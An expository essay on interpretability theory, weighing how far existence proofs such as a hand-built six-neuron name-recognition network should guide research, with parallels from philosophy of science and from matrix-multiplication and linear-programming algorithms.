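# How Much Should Existence Proofs About Network Mechanisms Steer Interpretability Research?

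## What an existence proof about a network mechanism says

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn their inputs into outputs. Most of the work consists of measuring what happens inside a network, but some of it is mathematical. A common mathematical result is the existence proof, which shows that some setting of a network's internal numbers would make it perform a task in a given way. This establishes that the mechanism is possible, but not that any network in use has it, so researchers still have to decide how hard to look for it and whether to build tools around it.

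A bad decision is harmful because the tools are built on assumptions. The sparse autoencoder, a widely used tool, rewrites a network's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a long learned list, with each item ideally matching one concept. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that every design of sparse autoencoder assumes the network encodes concepts in a particular way, and misses concepts encoded differently. Two popular designs need a flat boundary between a concept and everything else. Another fixes the number of active items in advance, which fits badly when some concepts take up more dimensions than others. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model lays out concepts such as days of the week, temperatures and colours along curved surfaces, and that sparse autoencoders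 tend to break these surfaces into fragments.

Theory is supposed to help with this. LessWrong hosts much of the theoretical work, and its index page, *Comp-In-Sup*, gives better methods of extracting features as the reason for doing it. But if a proof leads researchers to expect the wrong mechanism, they could just as easily build more mismatched tools.

### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (weights), adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. In most of the results below, that function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron "fires" when its output is above zero. The outputs of one layer, called its activations, are the inputs to the next.

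Training, not a person, sets the weights of a working model. It starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on examples. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand what it produces. For example, researchers understood only in retrospect that one small network trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) used a Fourier transform.

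The same review divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the description. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so instead of treating each neuron as a part, researchers talk about features and circuits. Features are properties of the input that a network represents internally and uses, and circuits are the parts of a network that compute some features from others. In representational superposition, a layer can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Computation in superposition is the stronger idea that a network can compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons when any one input needs only a few of those functions.

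### Eight famous names

*Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* (2026), a LessWrong post signed by Rick and Kyle, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A network has to recognise the names of eight famous athletes. Its input is one first name and one last name from the list, with a 1 in the slot for each name present and a 0 in every other slot. There are 64 possible pairs, and the network should output "famous" for the eight real ones and "not famous" for the other 56, such as Peyton Ruth.

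Eight neurons could do this, one per athlete, but Rick and Kyle did it with six. Each neuron has a list of four athletes, a weight of 1 on each of their first and last names, and a bias of −1. One name from the list gives 1 − 1 = 0, so the neuron doesn't fire, while two names give 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so it does. But the neuron also fires when the two names come from different athletes on its list. For example, a neuron whose list includes Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning fires for Peyton Ruth.

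The other neurons correct the mistake. Every athlete is on exactly three of the six lists. The output layer counts the neurons that fire and subtracts 2.5. A positive result means "famous".

- For Peyton Manning, both names are on lists 1, 3 and 5. Those neurons each output 1 and the other three output ReLU(0 + 0 − 1) = 0. The score is 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the answer is "famous".
- For Peyton Ruth, both names are on lists 1 and 3, and those neurons fire. Neurons 2 and 5 have one name each and output ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0. Neurons 4 and 6 have neither. The score is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the answer is "not famous".

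We can see why this works without checking all 64 cases. Each athlete gets a different three-digit binary code. Neuron 1's list contains the athletes whose first digit is 1, and neuron 4's contains those whose first digit is 0. Neurons 2 and 5 do the same for the second digit, and neurons 3 and 6 for the third. This assignment reproduces the scores in the post. A first name and a last name together activate one neuron for each digit on which their codes agree. They agree on all three digits if they belong to the same athlete and on at most two otherwise, so a cut-off of 2.5 always separates matching pairs from mismatched ones. An existence proof like this one, which gives the weights explicitly, is called a construction.

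With n athletes, each code needs log₂ n digits, and the network needs twice that many neurons. For four athletes it needs four neurons, so there is no saving. For 64 it needs 12, and for about a million it would need 40.

Rick and Kyle then trained a six-neuron network on the same task, expecting it to have room for little besides their solution. Training produced a hybrid of their solution and a method they had not anticipated. A couple of neurons counted in favor of famous pairs, much as in the construction, while others worked in pairs to count against the wrong combinations.

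In this second method, every first name has a score and the matching last name has the opposite score: Babe +1 and Ruth −1, Peyton +2 and Manning −2, and so on. One neuron computes ReLU(s), where s is the sum of the two scores, and another computes ReLU(−s). Peyton Manning gives 2 − 2 = 0, so both neurons output 0. Peyton Ruth gives 2 − 1 = 1, which activates the first neuron, and Babe Manning gives 1 − 2 = −1, which activates the second. The network treats a name as "not famous" if either neuron activates.

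This cancelling trick solves the task by itself, so Rick and Kyle built a second network with only two neurons. It can memorise any number of pairs, as long as no name belongs to two people on the list.

The "any number" result is less impressive because it relies on unlimited numerical precision. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a layer with a fixed number of neurons can distinguish any number of messages unless the precision of its values is also limited. If the scores must lie between −R and R and differ by at least δ, at most 1 + 2R/δ of them fit. The two-neuron network saves neurons by using more precise numbers. It also discards the athlete's identity, since every famous pair produces the same two zeros. Rick and Kyle hypothesize that a larger network may need the voting version for that reason, since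 it has to go on to retrieve facts about the person.

### What big-O notation leaves out

Theorists usually report quantities like these in big-O notation. A quantity f(n) is O(g(n)) if there is a constant C such that f(n) ≤ C·g(n) for every large enough n. The voting network needs O(log n) neurons, while a network with one neuron per athlete needs O(n). The symbol Ω means at least a constant times g(n), Θ means that both O and Ω hold, and a tilde, as in Õ, means that the author has also dropped logarithmic factors.

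The notation is good for comparing growth rates, but it hides the constant C and the size at which the comparison starts to hold, both of which can matter a lot. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni and colleagues (2024) considered a layer that must compute the AND of every pair among n yes-or-no variables, where an AND is true if both variables are. Using one neuron per pair takes n(n − 1)/2 neurons, which is O(n²). They proved that far fewer are enough for large n if only a few variables are true at once. Shi and colleagues state the bound as O(log⁸ n / ε²), where ε is the allowed error.

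If the hidden constant is 1 and ε is ignored, sharing neurons between pairs takes log⁸ n neurons, which Shi and colleagues calculate is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ at a million variables. One neuron per pair would take 5 × 10¹¹, or 20 times as many. At a thousand variables, one neuron per pair takes about 500,000, while sharing takes about 97 million. Accepting an error of 0.1 multiplies the number for sharing by 100, which removes its advantage at a million variables too. Switching from base-2 to natural logarithms divides that number by about 19, though big-O notation treats the two versions as the same result. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a sharper analysis might show that fewer neurons are enough. The formula alone therefore doesn't determine whether the construction would fit inside a layer of realistic size, though this is not a flaw in the theorem.

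### Four claims

The claim that networks can memorise names by voting might mean any of four things, each of which needs a different kind of evidence: that some weights do this, that training produces such weights, that a particular trained network uses them, or that large models do.

Arithmetic proves that some weights do this, for both voting and cancelling, so no measurement on a language model could overturn the result. Philosophers of science would call the argument a how-possibly explanation, an account of one way something could come about.

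An existence proof doesn't show whether training will find the weights, and the evidence on learnability is mixed. Training reached the voting mechanism only as part of a hybrid. It reliably reached the two-neuron cancelling solution when Rick and Kyle used LeakyReLU neurons (a variant of ReLU that lets a little of a negative input through) and started them with negative scores. From other starting points, it needed help, such as an aggressive learning-rate schedule or the noise from small training batches. Once training reached the solution, it was fairly stable. Random changes of about 10% to each parameter hurt accuracy, but further training restored it. Shi and colleagues note that the formal constructions in this literature come with no guarantee that training finds them. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation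 in Superposition*, until recently people had designed every example of computation in superposition by hand.

Finding out whether a particular trained network uses a mechanism requires looking inside it. Accuracy isn't enough, because a six-neuron network could score perfectly by voting, by cancelling or by a mixture of the two. Rick and Kyle expected voting, and the accuracy figure alone would have given them no reason to change their minds. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels. At the bottom, some decoder can predict the feature from the activations better than it could be guessed without them. At the top, the explanation correctly predicts the results of changes that nobody used to fit it. A claim about the mechanism a network actually uses belongs near the top.

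The name example has a counterpart in large language models. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for single neurons that stand for well-known people and places in Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. For each of 200 names, they picked the neuron that responded most strongly and steadily across different prompts about it. When they reversed the sign of that neuron's activation, the model lost much of its ability to recall facts about the name in 131 of the 200 cases, while otherwise working normally. In another test, they replaced the name in a question with a placeholder and switched on the matching neuron. The model's top five guesses included a correct answer for 63.3% of 109 questions, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another name's neuron. Using several neurons instead of one barely helped.

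That looks more like one neuron per person, the plain solution that the voting construction improves on, than like voting or cancelling. It isn't strong evidence against voting in general, because the search was for single neurons, all the names were popular, 69 of the 200 neurons failed the test, and the causal evidence was weaker in the six other models that Yona and colleagues examined. Still, someone who relied on the construction alone to predict how language models work would have had little reason to expect this result.

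### Lower bounds, asymptotic results and toy models

A lower bound is a proof that a task *cannot* be done with fewer resources than a stated amount. The name task has a simple one: a single hidden neuron is never enough. The neuron's input is a first-name weight plus a last-name weight plus a bias, and the network's output can only rise or only fall as that input grows. So one threshold t on the sum of the two weights has to separate the famous pairs from the rest. Suppose the famous pairs lie above it. Then Babe + Ruth > t and Peyton + Manning > t, and the four weights together exceed 2t. But Babe + Manning and Peyton + Ruth must both be at most t, so the same four weights together are at most 2t, which is a contradiction. (If the famous pairs lie below the threshold, the same argument runs in reverse.)

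Unlike a construction, this lower bound covers every setting of the weights, including whatever training finds, so a researcher can rule out a one-neuron solution without inspecting the network. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a much more general lower bound, under which an architecture that can be set to output n chosen ANDs in any order needs a width of Ω(√(n log n)). The bound assumes a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight. It applies to the whole family of orderings, so a network for one particular ordering may need far less width.

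An asymptotic result describes what happens as some size grows without limit. Existence proofs and lower bounds can be asymptotic, but they don't have to be. The six-neuron network is exact for eight names, and the argument against one neuron already works for two names. The theorem about pairwise ANDs is both an existence proof and asymptotic, so someone planning experiments has to ask about constants as well as training.

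A toy model is a small network on an artificial task, simple enough to understand completely. It is a construction if a person sets the weights and an experiment if training does. An experiment can reveal mechanisms that nobody had thought of, such as the cancelling trick, but those mechanisms may depend on details of the task. If the list had included Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps and DeAndre Jordan, exact cancellation would give Jordan and Phelps the same score, and Michael and DeAndre the same score, so the network would classify DeAndre Phelps as famous. Real names often overlap like this, so the cancelling trick probably suits the toy task better than ordinary text.

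## Possible and actual mechanisms in the philosophy of science

Philosophers distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe how something could come about, from how-actually explanations, which describe how it does. William Dray introduced the term "how-possibly" in the 1950s while arguing about explanation in history. Most philosophers of science then thought that explaining an event meant deducing it from general laws and earlier conditions, which would show that it had to happen. Dray thought that historians often explain events well without showing that they had to happen.

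In *Explaining Why and Explaining How* (1957), Dray discusses a radio broadcast of a baseball game. The announcer said that a long fly ball was about to hit high up on the fence, and then that the centre fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high couldn't see how. The fielder had run up the ladder of the scorekeeper's platform at the back of the field. Learning this removes a good reason for thinking that he couldn't have caught the ball, which for Dray is the job of a how-possibly explanation. It doesn't show that he was bound to catch it, or why he tried.

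Similarly, someone might assume that recognising eight athletes takes eight neurons, and the voting network from the previous section removes the reason for thinking so by doing it with six. But in the fielder's case, he really did use the ladder, and the spectators saw him do it. Later philosophers mostly use "how-possibly" for mechanisms that nobody has yet seen at work, which is the sense that fits existence proofs.

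### Craver's two scales

*When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) helped bring the distinction into the study of mechanisms. On Craver's account, a model explains a system's behaviour if it correctly describes the parts that produce the behaviour, what they do and how they fit together. Matching the behaviour isn't enough. For example, a machine built from Tinkertoys (a wooden construction toy) plays unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody thinks its moving parts explain how humans play. Craver calls this a merely phenomenal model because it only reproduces inputs and outputs.

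A how-possibly model goes further. Its author offers it as an explanation, but its parts are guesses, and there may be little evidence that they exist. (The Tinkertoy machine would become a how-possibly model, and a bad one, if someone proposed that brains work the way it does.) How-plausibly models come next on the scale and fit, more or less closely, what researchers already know about the parts and their organisation. How-actually models are at the far end and describe the real mechanism.

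Craver's second scale runs from sketches to complete descriptions. A sketch has gaps, and researchers sometimes cover them with words such as "encode", "represent" and "process" without saying what the activity consists of. These words are also common in interpretability research.

Readers of a construction can easily confuse the two scales. The voting network is complete, since Rick and Kyle specified every weight, but as an account of a language model it is only a how-possibly model. By contrast, Yona and colleagues found real neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that the model needs for recalling facts about particular people, but the rest of the route from name to fact is still a sketch. Persson (2012), in *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly*, counts even this sort of account as how-possibly, because it establishes that a mechanism exists without filling in the details. So a reader can't tell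 from the label alone whether an account lacks evidence or detail.

Craver cares about the real mechanism because someone who knows it can predict what happens when conditions change. He cites Daniel Povinelli's experiments in which chimpanzees had to use a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a trap in its floor. Only three of seven learned to do it. When Povinelli turned the tube over, which made the trap harmless, those three kept inserting the stick from the end furthest from the peanut. They seemed to have learned a rule that worked without learning why it worked.

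### Is a how-possibly explanation unfinished?

According to Pearson (2018), in *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*, the common view among philosophers of biology is that how-possibly explanations are incomplete. The argument for this goes roughly as follows:

1. To explain something is to identify what actually produces it.
2. A how-possibly explanation identifies something that would produce it, but some of the evidence or some of the causal factors are missing.
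3. Adding what is missing would turn it into a how-actually explanation.
4. **Thus:** a how-possibly explanation is an unfinished how-actually explanation.

Robert Brandon's account of evolutionary adaptation is the standard example. Brandon asks for five kinds of evidence: that selection acted on the trait, why the environment favoured it, that organisms inherit it, how the population was structured, and which version of the trait came first. An explanation with some but not all of this evidence shows only how the trait could have evolved. David Resnik also regards such explanations as incomplete, but thinks they are useful because they give researchers something to look for.

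Dray would reject the first premise. "How could that have happened, given what we know?" is a question in its own right, and the ladder answers it fully. Dray concedes that one can always also ask why the catch had to happen, but that is a new question, and being able to ask it doesn't make the answer to the first question incomplete. Carl Hempel, the main defender of explanation by laws, replied that people won't be fully satisfied until they have both answers. That may be true of many people, but it is a claim about what they want to know, so it does little to support the premise.

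Patrick Forber objects to the third premise. *How-Possibly Explanations in Quantum Computer Science* (Cuffaro, 2014) describes him as treating how-possibly explanation as a formal exercise of deriving which outcomes a set of assumptions allows. Finding out which possibility is the real one is a different, empirical task. This distinction fits existence proofs well, since the proof about six neurons doesn't depend on data. The third premise still seems right that data are needed to test the hypothesis that language models recognise names by voting.

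Pearson argues that a model can also show whether a general strategy of explanation suits a problem, even if the model's details are wrong. Pearson's example is Wilhelm His, a nineteenth-century biologist who built simple physical models of how animals develop. By analogy, the voting network might justify looking for mechanisms that involve several neurons at once, even if no language model contains that exact circuit. This use probably matters most for a research agenda, but it is easy to overstate. The construction shows that such a strategy could succeed, but how likely it is to succeed depends on what training tends to produce.

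Most of the dispute goes away once we specify the question. A construction that completely answers whether eight names need eight neurons barely begins to explain how Qwen recognises athletes.

*How to Explain How-Possibly* also distinguishes showing *that* something is possible from explaining *how*. On its account, a how-possibly explanation must enable its audience to imagine how the thing could come about. Some existence proofs don't meet this requirement. For example, a mathematician can prove that good weights exist by showing that randomly chosen weights have a nonzero chance of working, without showing why they work. The voting network meets the requirement because anyone can follow the count of matching digits.

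### Two senses of "possible"

*How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?* (Verreault-Julien, 2018) distinguishes how-possibly from how-actually explanations by what they claim. A how-actually explanation has the form "p because q". An abstract for the conference *Necessity and Possibility in Science* gives Verreault-Julien's formula for the how-possibly version as "possibly, p because q". A model is evidence for one claim or the other. On this view, the evidence for a how-possibly explanation can be conclusive. In the name task, p is that the network accepts only famous pairs and q is that its neurons vote. Arithmetic settles "possibly, p because q" for a six-neuron network.

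But "possibly" has two meanings. Something is epistemically possible if nothing we know rules it out, and objectively possible if the system could really do it, whatever anyone knows. The name task has examples of each without the other:

- Before anyone works out the lower bound, a one-neuron solution is epistemically possible. It was never objectively possible, because no choice of weights gives one.
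- Before Rick and Kyle looked inside their trained network, it was epistemically possible that it worked purely by voting. Once they found the hybrid, it no longer was. Pure voting remained objectively possible for a network of that size, since other weights produce it.

Looking inside one network can therefore remove every reason for expecting the mechanism there, even though the existence proof still holds.

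The proof is also limited to ReLU neurons that receive exactly one first name and one last name in separate slots. A language model receives names as pieces of text surrounded by other text, has many layers, and often uses a different nonlinear function. That such a model could vote on names is a separate possibility claim, which the small network supports but doesn't prove. I expect it's true, because a large model has plenty of room to build something like the separate slots first, but someone would have to construct the mechanism in such a model to be sure.

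Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, argues that a toy model can correctly represent both a phenomenon and its proposed explanation, yet still provide only a possible explanation. Suppose a language model recognises athletes and also contains six neurons that fire in exactly the voting pattern. If later layers don't use those neurons' output, the account describes both the recognition and the neurons accurately, but the neurons don't explain the recognition. Researchers therefore need causal tests as well as measurements of what neurons respond to.

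### Does anything go?

If a model only has to show how something *could* work, it seems almost any model will pass. Cuffaro reports that Richard Reiner called the spread of how-possibly explanation a "sociological risk". Economists face a similar charge, because many of their models describe imaginary markets and are not meant to explain a real one.

In a 2021 paper on how-possibly explanations in economics, Till Grüne-Yanoff and Philippe Verreault-Julien respond to the charge that anything goes. They separate the two kinds of possibility and argue that claims about either can fail. An author who says a mechanism is epistemically possible has to show that it is consistent with current knowledge, and one who says it is objectively possible needs evidence about what the system can do.

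I think this reply works, but true possibility claims can still be trivial, and this problem is especially bad for neural networks. With 64 neurons, one for each pair of names, a network can label the 64 pairs in any way, so we learn almost nothing about the task from the fact that some weights solve it. The claim becomes interesting at six neurons because that is fewer than the obvious method needs, and it would be more interesting with a limit on the precision of the weights. With any existence proof, it helps to ask how tight the restrictions are and whether the networks people care about face the same ones.

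Reinhard (2025), in *Elucidating and embedding*, uses two cases from origin-of-life research to distinguish two kinds of how-possibly explanation by their function. An elucidating explanation specifies a possible process and demonstrates that it works. An embedding explanation shows where the thing under study fits in a space of possibilities, given suitable constraints. Reinhard argues that sorting explanations by function captures scientific practice better than sorting them by type of possibility.

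The voting construction is elucidating when taken alone. The embedding comes from putting it next to its rivals, as in this comparison of three ways to recognise the eight athletes:

| Mechanism | Neurons | Neurons active for a famous pair | Result if one neuron is stuck at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per athlete | 8 | 1 | The network rejects one athlete |
| Voting | 6 | 3 | The network rejects four athletes |
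| Cancelling | 2 | 0 | The network accepts 28 of the 56 wrong pairs |

The last column follows from the weights. In the voting network, each neuron's list has four athletes, and losing a vote drops each athlete from three votes to two, below the cut-off of 2.5. In the cancelling network, half of the wrong pairs have a positive total and half have a negative one, and each neuron catches one half. The three intact networks have the same accuracy, but a researcher can distinguish them by measuring the quantities in the last two columns.

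A construction can be useful for this purpose even if no trained network uses it, but it must be a serious competitor. The table is incomplete, since it omits Rick and Kyle's hybrid.

### When there is little left to ask

Cuffaro makes a stronger case for how-possibly explanations, arguing that in some parts of computer science, once we have one, there is hardly any point in asking for the how-actually explanation.

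SelectionSort and MergeSort both sort a list of n numbers. SelectionSort repeatedly finds the smallest remaining number and puts it next in line, which takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. MergeSort takes a number of steps proportional to n log n at worst. For a thousand numbers, SelectionSort makes 499,500 comparisons, while n log₂ n is about 10,000. Cuffaro argues that MergeSort finishes first because each program's code defines a set of routes to the sorted list, and MergeSort's routes are shorter. A how-actually explanation would instead record everything both computers did on one particular list, but without comparing the available routes, it would mostly restate that SelectionSort took longer.

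He argues that the same is true of quantum computers, which can solve some problems, such as factoring large numbers, exponentially faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. Physicists and computer scientists explain this advantage by comparing the states each machine can be in and the moves it can make between them. Lance Fortnow emphasises interference, which lets computational paths that lead to wrong answers cancel out. Artur Ekert and Richard Jozsa emphasise entanglement, which gives a group of quantum particles a far larger space of states than a group of classical particles has. Neither explanation requires knowing which path a particular machine took.

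This seems right to me for questions that compare kinds of machine, such as "Why can 12 neurons recognise 64 athletes?", which the binary codes answer. Much of neural network theory addresses similar questions about architectures, and the answers aren't incomplete just because they don't describe a trained model.

I don't think the argument carries over to interpretability. In the sorting example, we know which program each computer is running because someone wrote it, but we're still trying to find that out for a trained network. Even in the quantum case, Cuffaro accepts that interference and entanglement are rival explanations and expects further empirical research to help decide between them. So there is "little left to ask" only after we've settled the fairly important question of which mechanism is at work.

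### Could we understand the actual mechanism?

All of this assumes that people could recognise the actual mechanism if they found it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the assumption explicit. They define an explanation as faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations at each layer, as well as its outputs. By this standard, "it votes" is an unfaithful explanation of the cancelling network, even though voting would produce the same outputs. But a faithful explanation might still be impossible for any human to follow.

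Their principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise (that is, when they handle new inputs by using regularities in their training data). The strong form covers everything important to the network's behaviour, and the weak form covers most of it. The conjecture would be false if the network relied on a large or important set of "alien concepts" that nobody could translate into human terms, even with effort and good tools.

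Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that the principle is true. They also restrict it to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class" and leave the definition of that class to future work, so it isn't yet precise enough to prove or refute. They do say that convincing evidence against even the weak form should make interpretability researchers reconsider what they work on.

Existence proofs provide very little evidence either way. People write constructions, so the mechanisms in them are nearly always ones that people can understand, and a growing collection of them reflects what mathematicians can devise more than what training produces. Rick and Kyle's experiment is slightly better evidence for optimism, since training produced a method they hadn't thought of and they could still work it out, but that network had only six neurons.

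## When asymptotic results guided or misled algorithm design

Interpretability researchers have had only a few years to find out how useful existence proofs are. Computer scientists have worked with similar results for much longer, most of them asymptotic, and the record is mixed. Programmers mostly ignored the later theory of matrix multiplication. In linear programming, a method with a terrible worst-case guarantee outperformed the first method with a good one. Claude Shannon's proof that nearly ideal codes exist gave engineers no code they could use, but it guided them for decades.

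### Strassen's seven products

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and neural networks spend most of their running time multiplying matrices. Each entry in the product of two n × n matrices is a sum of n products, so computing the n² entries separately takes n³ multiplications. For n = 2 that makes eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply A and B with seven:

- P₁ = (A₁₁ + A₂₂)(B₁₁ + B₂₂)
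- P₂ = (A₂₁ + A₂₂)B₁₁
- P₃ = A₁₁(B₁₂ − B₂₂)
- P₄ = A₂₂(B₂₁ − B₁₁)
- P₅ = (A₁₁ + A₁₂)B₂₂
- P₆ = (A₂₁ − A₁₁)(B₁₁ + B₁₂)
- P₇ = (A₁₂ − A₂₂)(B₂₁ + B₂₂)

The entries of the product are C₁₁ = P₁ + P₄ − P₅ + P₇, C₁₂ = P₃ + P₅, C₂₁ = P₂ + P₄ and C₂₂ = P₁ − P₂ + P₃ + P₆. For example, P₃ + P₅ expands to A₁₁B₁₂ − A₁₁B₂₂ + A₁₁B₂₂ + A₁₂B₂₂. The two middle terms cancel, which leaves the correct entry.

For single numbers this isn't worthwhile, because Strassen's method takes 18 additions and the ordinary one takes four. But the A's and B's can be blocks of a larger matrix, and multiplying large blocks takes far more work than adding them. A program can apply the method again to each block product. Each time n doubles, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of seven instead of eight, so the total grows as n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.81.

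Theorists use ω for the smallest achievable power of n in the time needed to multiply two n × n matrices, ignoring arbitrarily small margins. ω can't be below 2, since the product has n² entries, and many theorists hoped it was exactly 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported opinions about "exponent two" that were based on a sense of how the world should be. Decades of work had lowered the upper bound to 2.371177 by the summer of 2026.

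OpenAI then published AI-generated proofs that lowered it to 2.258 in September and to 9/4, or 2.25, in October. In November, OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument. If a faster method existed, someone could use it to repeatedly compress a kind of network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than a separately proved minimum, which is a contradiction.

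The lower bound also applies to every fixed size n ≥ 2, requiring at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. It is weak at small sizes. An older bound of about 2.5n², which theorists overlook when they compare only exponents, is higher until n reaches about 625.

### From an exponent to a program

OpenAI's October proof established that suitable algorithms exist without constructing them. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, soon supplied explicit versions. Pass's basic trick obtains c + 2 polynomial products from c multiplications. It encodes the inputs so that most of the unwanted terms cancel, which leaves a gap in the combined output, and then puts part of an extra product in the gap. Using the trick in many variables at once gives any exponent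 above

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

At c = 10 this is 2.367, already below the old record. At c = 100 it is 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows.

Even so, Pass describes the hidden constants as enormous. The formulas imply that the algorithm's central fixed identity would have to split a matrix into more than 10^100 rows of blocks just to match Strassen's exponent.

Even a far smaller constant would make the new method impractical. Suppose it took 10⁶ · n^(9/4) operations and the ordinary method took n³. The new method would be faster only if n^(3/4) > 10⁶, or n > 10⁸. A matrix of that size has 10^16 entries and takes up 20 petabytes at two bytes per entry. At n = 10,000, a more realistic size for a layer of a language model, the new method would need a thousand times as many operations as the ordinary one. If the comparison were with Strassen's method, and its constant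 were 1, the crossover would rise to about n = 6 × 10^10.

Most software still multiplies matrices with the ordinary cubic method. *FalconGEMM* (Zhu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) notes that chip makers' libraries already run this method close to the hardware's peak speed. *A Framework for Practical Parallel Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Benson and Ballard, 2014) gives operation counts for n × n matrices of 1.75n³ + 2.75n² for one round of Strassen's method and 2n³ − n² for the ordinary method, so by operation count alone Strassen's method should be faster from n = 16. But *Strassen Multisystolic Array Hardware Architectures* (2025) lists published CPU and GPU implementations that became faster only at sizes between 896 and 20,000. Strassen's method has to move its extra sums to and from memory, and the operation count doesn't include that.

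Programs use Strassen's trick for a few rounds and then switch to ordinary multiplication. According to *Generating Families of Practical Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2016), the additions and memory traffic in further rounds take more time than those rounds save, and rounding errors get worse after the second round. A lower exponent isn't enough to make a method fast in practice. Benson and Ballard implemented a method with exponent 2.775, the lowest anyone had implemented at the time, and found it impractical at the sizes they tried. Some methods with higher exponents did better because they matched the shape of the matrices.

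*FalconGEMM* applies this lesson by estimating the running time for each matrix shape and chip, then choosing between a fast method and the ordinary one. Zhu and colleagues measured average gains of 7.59% to 17.85% over standard libraries. These gains are useful and about as large as one would expect, since one round of Strassen removes an eighth of the multiplications and two rounds remove just under a quarter.

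The theorem also assumes exact arithmetic. In a language model, different rows of a matrix belong to different pieces of text, and Strassen's sums mix them. If the program rounds the sums to eight bits, the unwanted terms may not cancel completely. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) replaced one user's text in a batch and checked whether another user's answers changed. On one model, 39.6% to 51.8% of the answers changed under fast methods whose accuracy looked nearly normal, while none changed under ordinary multiplication at the same precision.

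They also proved that any method that never mixes later rows into the products used for earlier outputs needs as many multiplications as the ordinary method. This proof guided the design by ruling out one of the two obvious repairs, so they kept the mixing and undid it exactly by doing the sums on small whole numbers. Their version uses 49 block products instead of 64 and raised a serving system's throughput by 1.2% to 5.6%.

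### Galactic algorithms

Pass calls the 9/4 algorithm "galactic". In *Galactic Algorithms*, Lipton (2010) uses the term for algorithms with wonderful asymptotic behaviour that nobody runs. An extreme example comes from Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour's work on graphs. David Johnson joked that for any graph that fits in the known universe, a running time of n^70 would be preferable to a constant running time if the constant were one of Robertson and Seymour's.

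Lipton defends such an algorithm on four grounds. Its techniques may turn up in practical algorithms, computers may change enough to make it practical, later researchers may improve it, and it may refute a lower bound that everyone believed. The last ground applies even if nobody runs the algorithm. For example, a polynomial-time method for factoring large numbers would change what people believe about factoring even if it were too slow to use.

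Lipton included Strassen's algorithm on his list, and the computer scientist Michael Mitzenmacher objected in the comments that his students implemented it every year and found it faster than ordinary multiplication once matrix dimensions reached the tens. Other commenters replied that the students were comparing it with a simple program for ordinary multiplication, which careful tuning can make ten or more times faster. Both sides could be right about their own machines, and Strassen's algorithm has since become useful even when compared with tuned libraries. The methods with exponents near 2.37 have not become useful in practice, so Lipton's defence is stronger as a claim about the field as a whole than as a forecast about any one algorithm.

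### Linear programming

A linear program is the problem of finding the best value of a linear quantity, such as profit, under linear constraints, such as limits on materials and working hours. The plans that satisfy every constraint form a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces, and if a best plan exists, there is normally one at a corner. George Dantzig's simplex method, from 1947, starts at a corner and repeatedly moves along an edge to a better one.

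In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty described a distorted cube on which the simplex method, using Dantzig's rule for choosing edges, visits every corner. A cube in d dimensions has 2^d corners, so a problem with only 50 variables can take about 10^15 steps. But on practical problems the number of steps is usually a small multiple of the number of constraints, so users had no reason to give up the method.

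Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size). At each step, the method tests the centre of an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that contains a solution. If the centre breaks a constraint, the method discards the half on the wrong side and draws a slightly smaller ellipsoid around the rest. The result made the front page of the *New York Times*, but the method was far too slow to replace the simplex method.

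The ellipsoid method is slow in practice even though its running-time bound has no huge hidden constant. In d dimensions, each step multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by roughly e^(−1/(2d)). Gaining one decimal digit of accuracy in every direction means dividing the volume by 10^d, which takes about 4.6d² steps. With 1,000 variables, that is 4.6 million steps, each of which updates about a million numbers. The basic method shrinks the ellipsoid at this rate on easy and hard problems alike, so it nearly always performs close to its worst case, while simplex almost never does.

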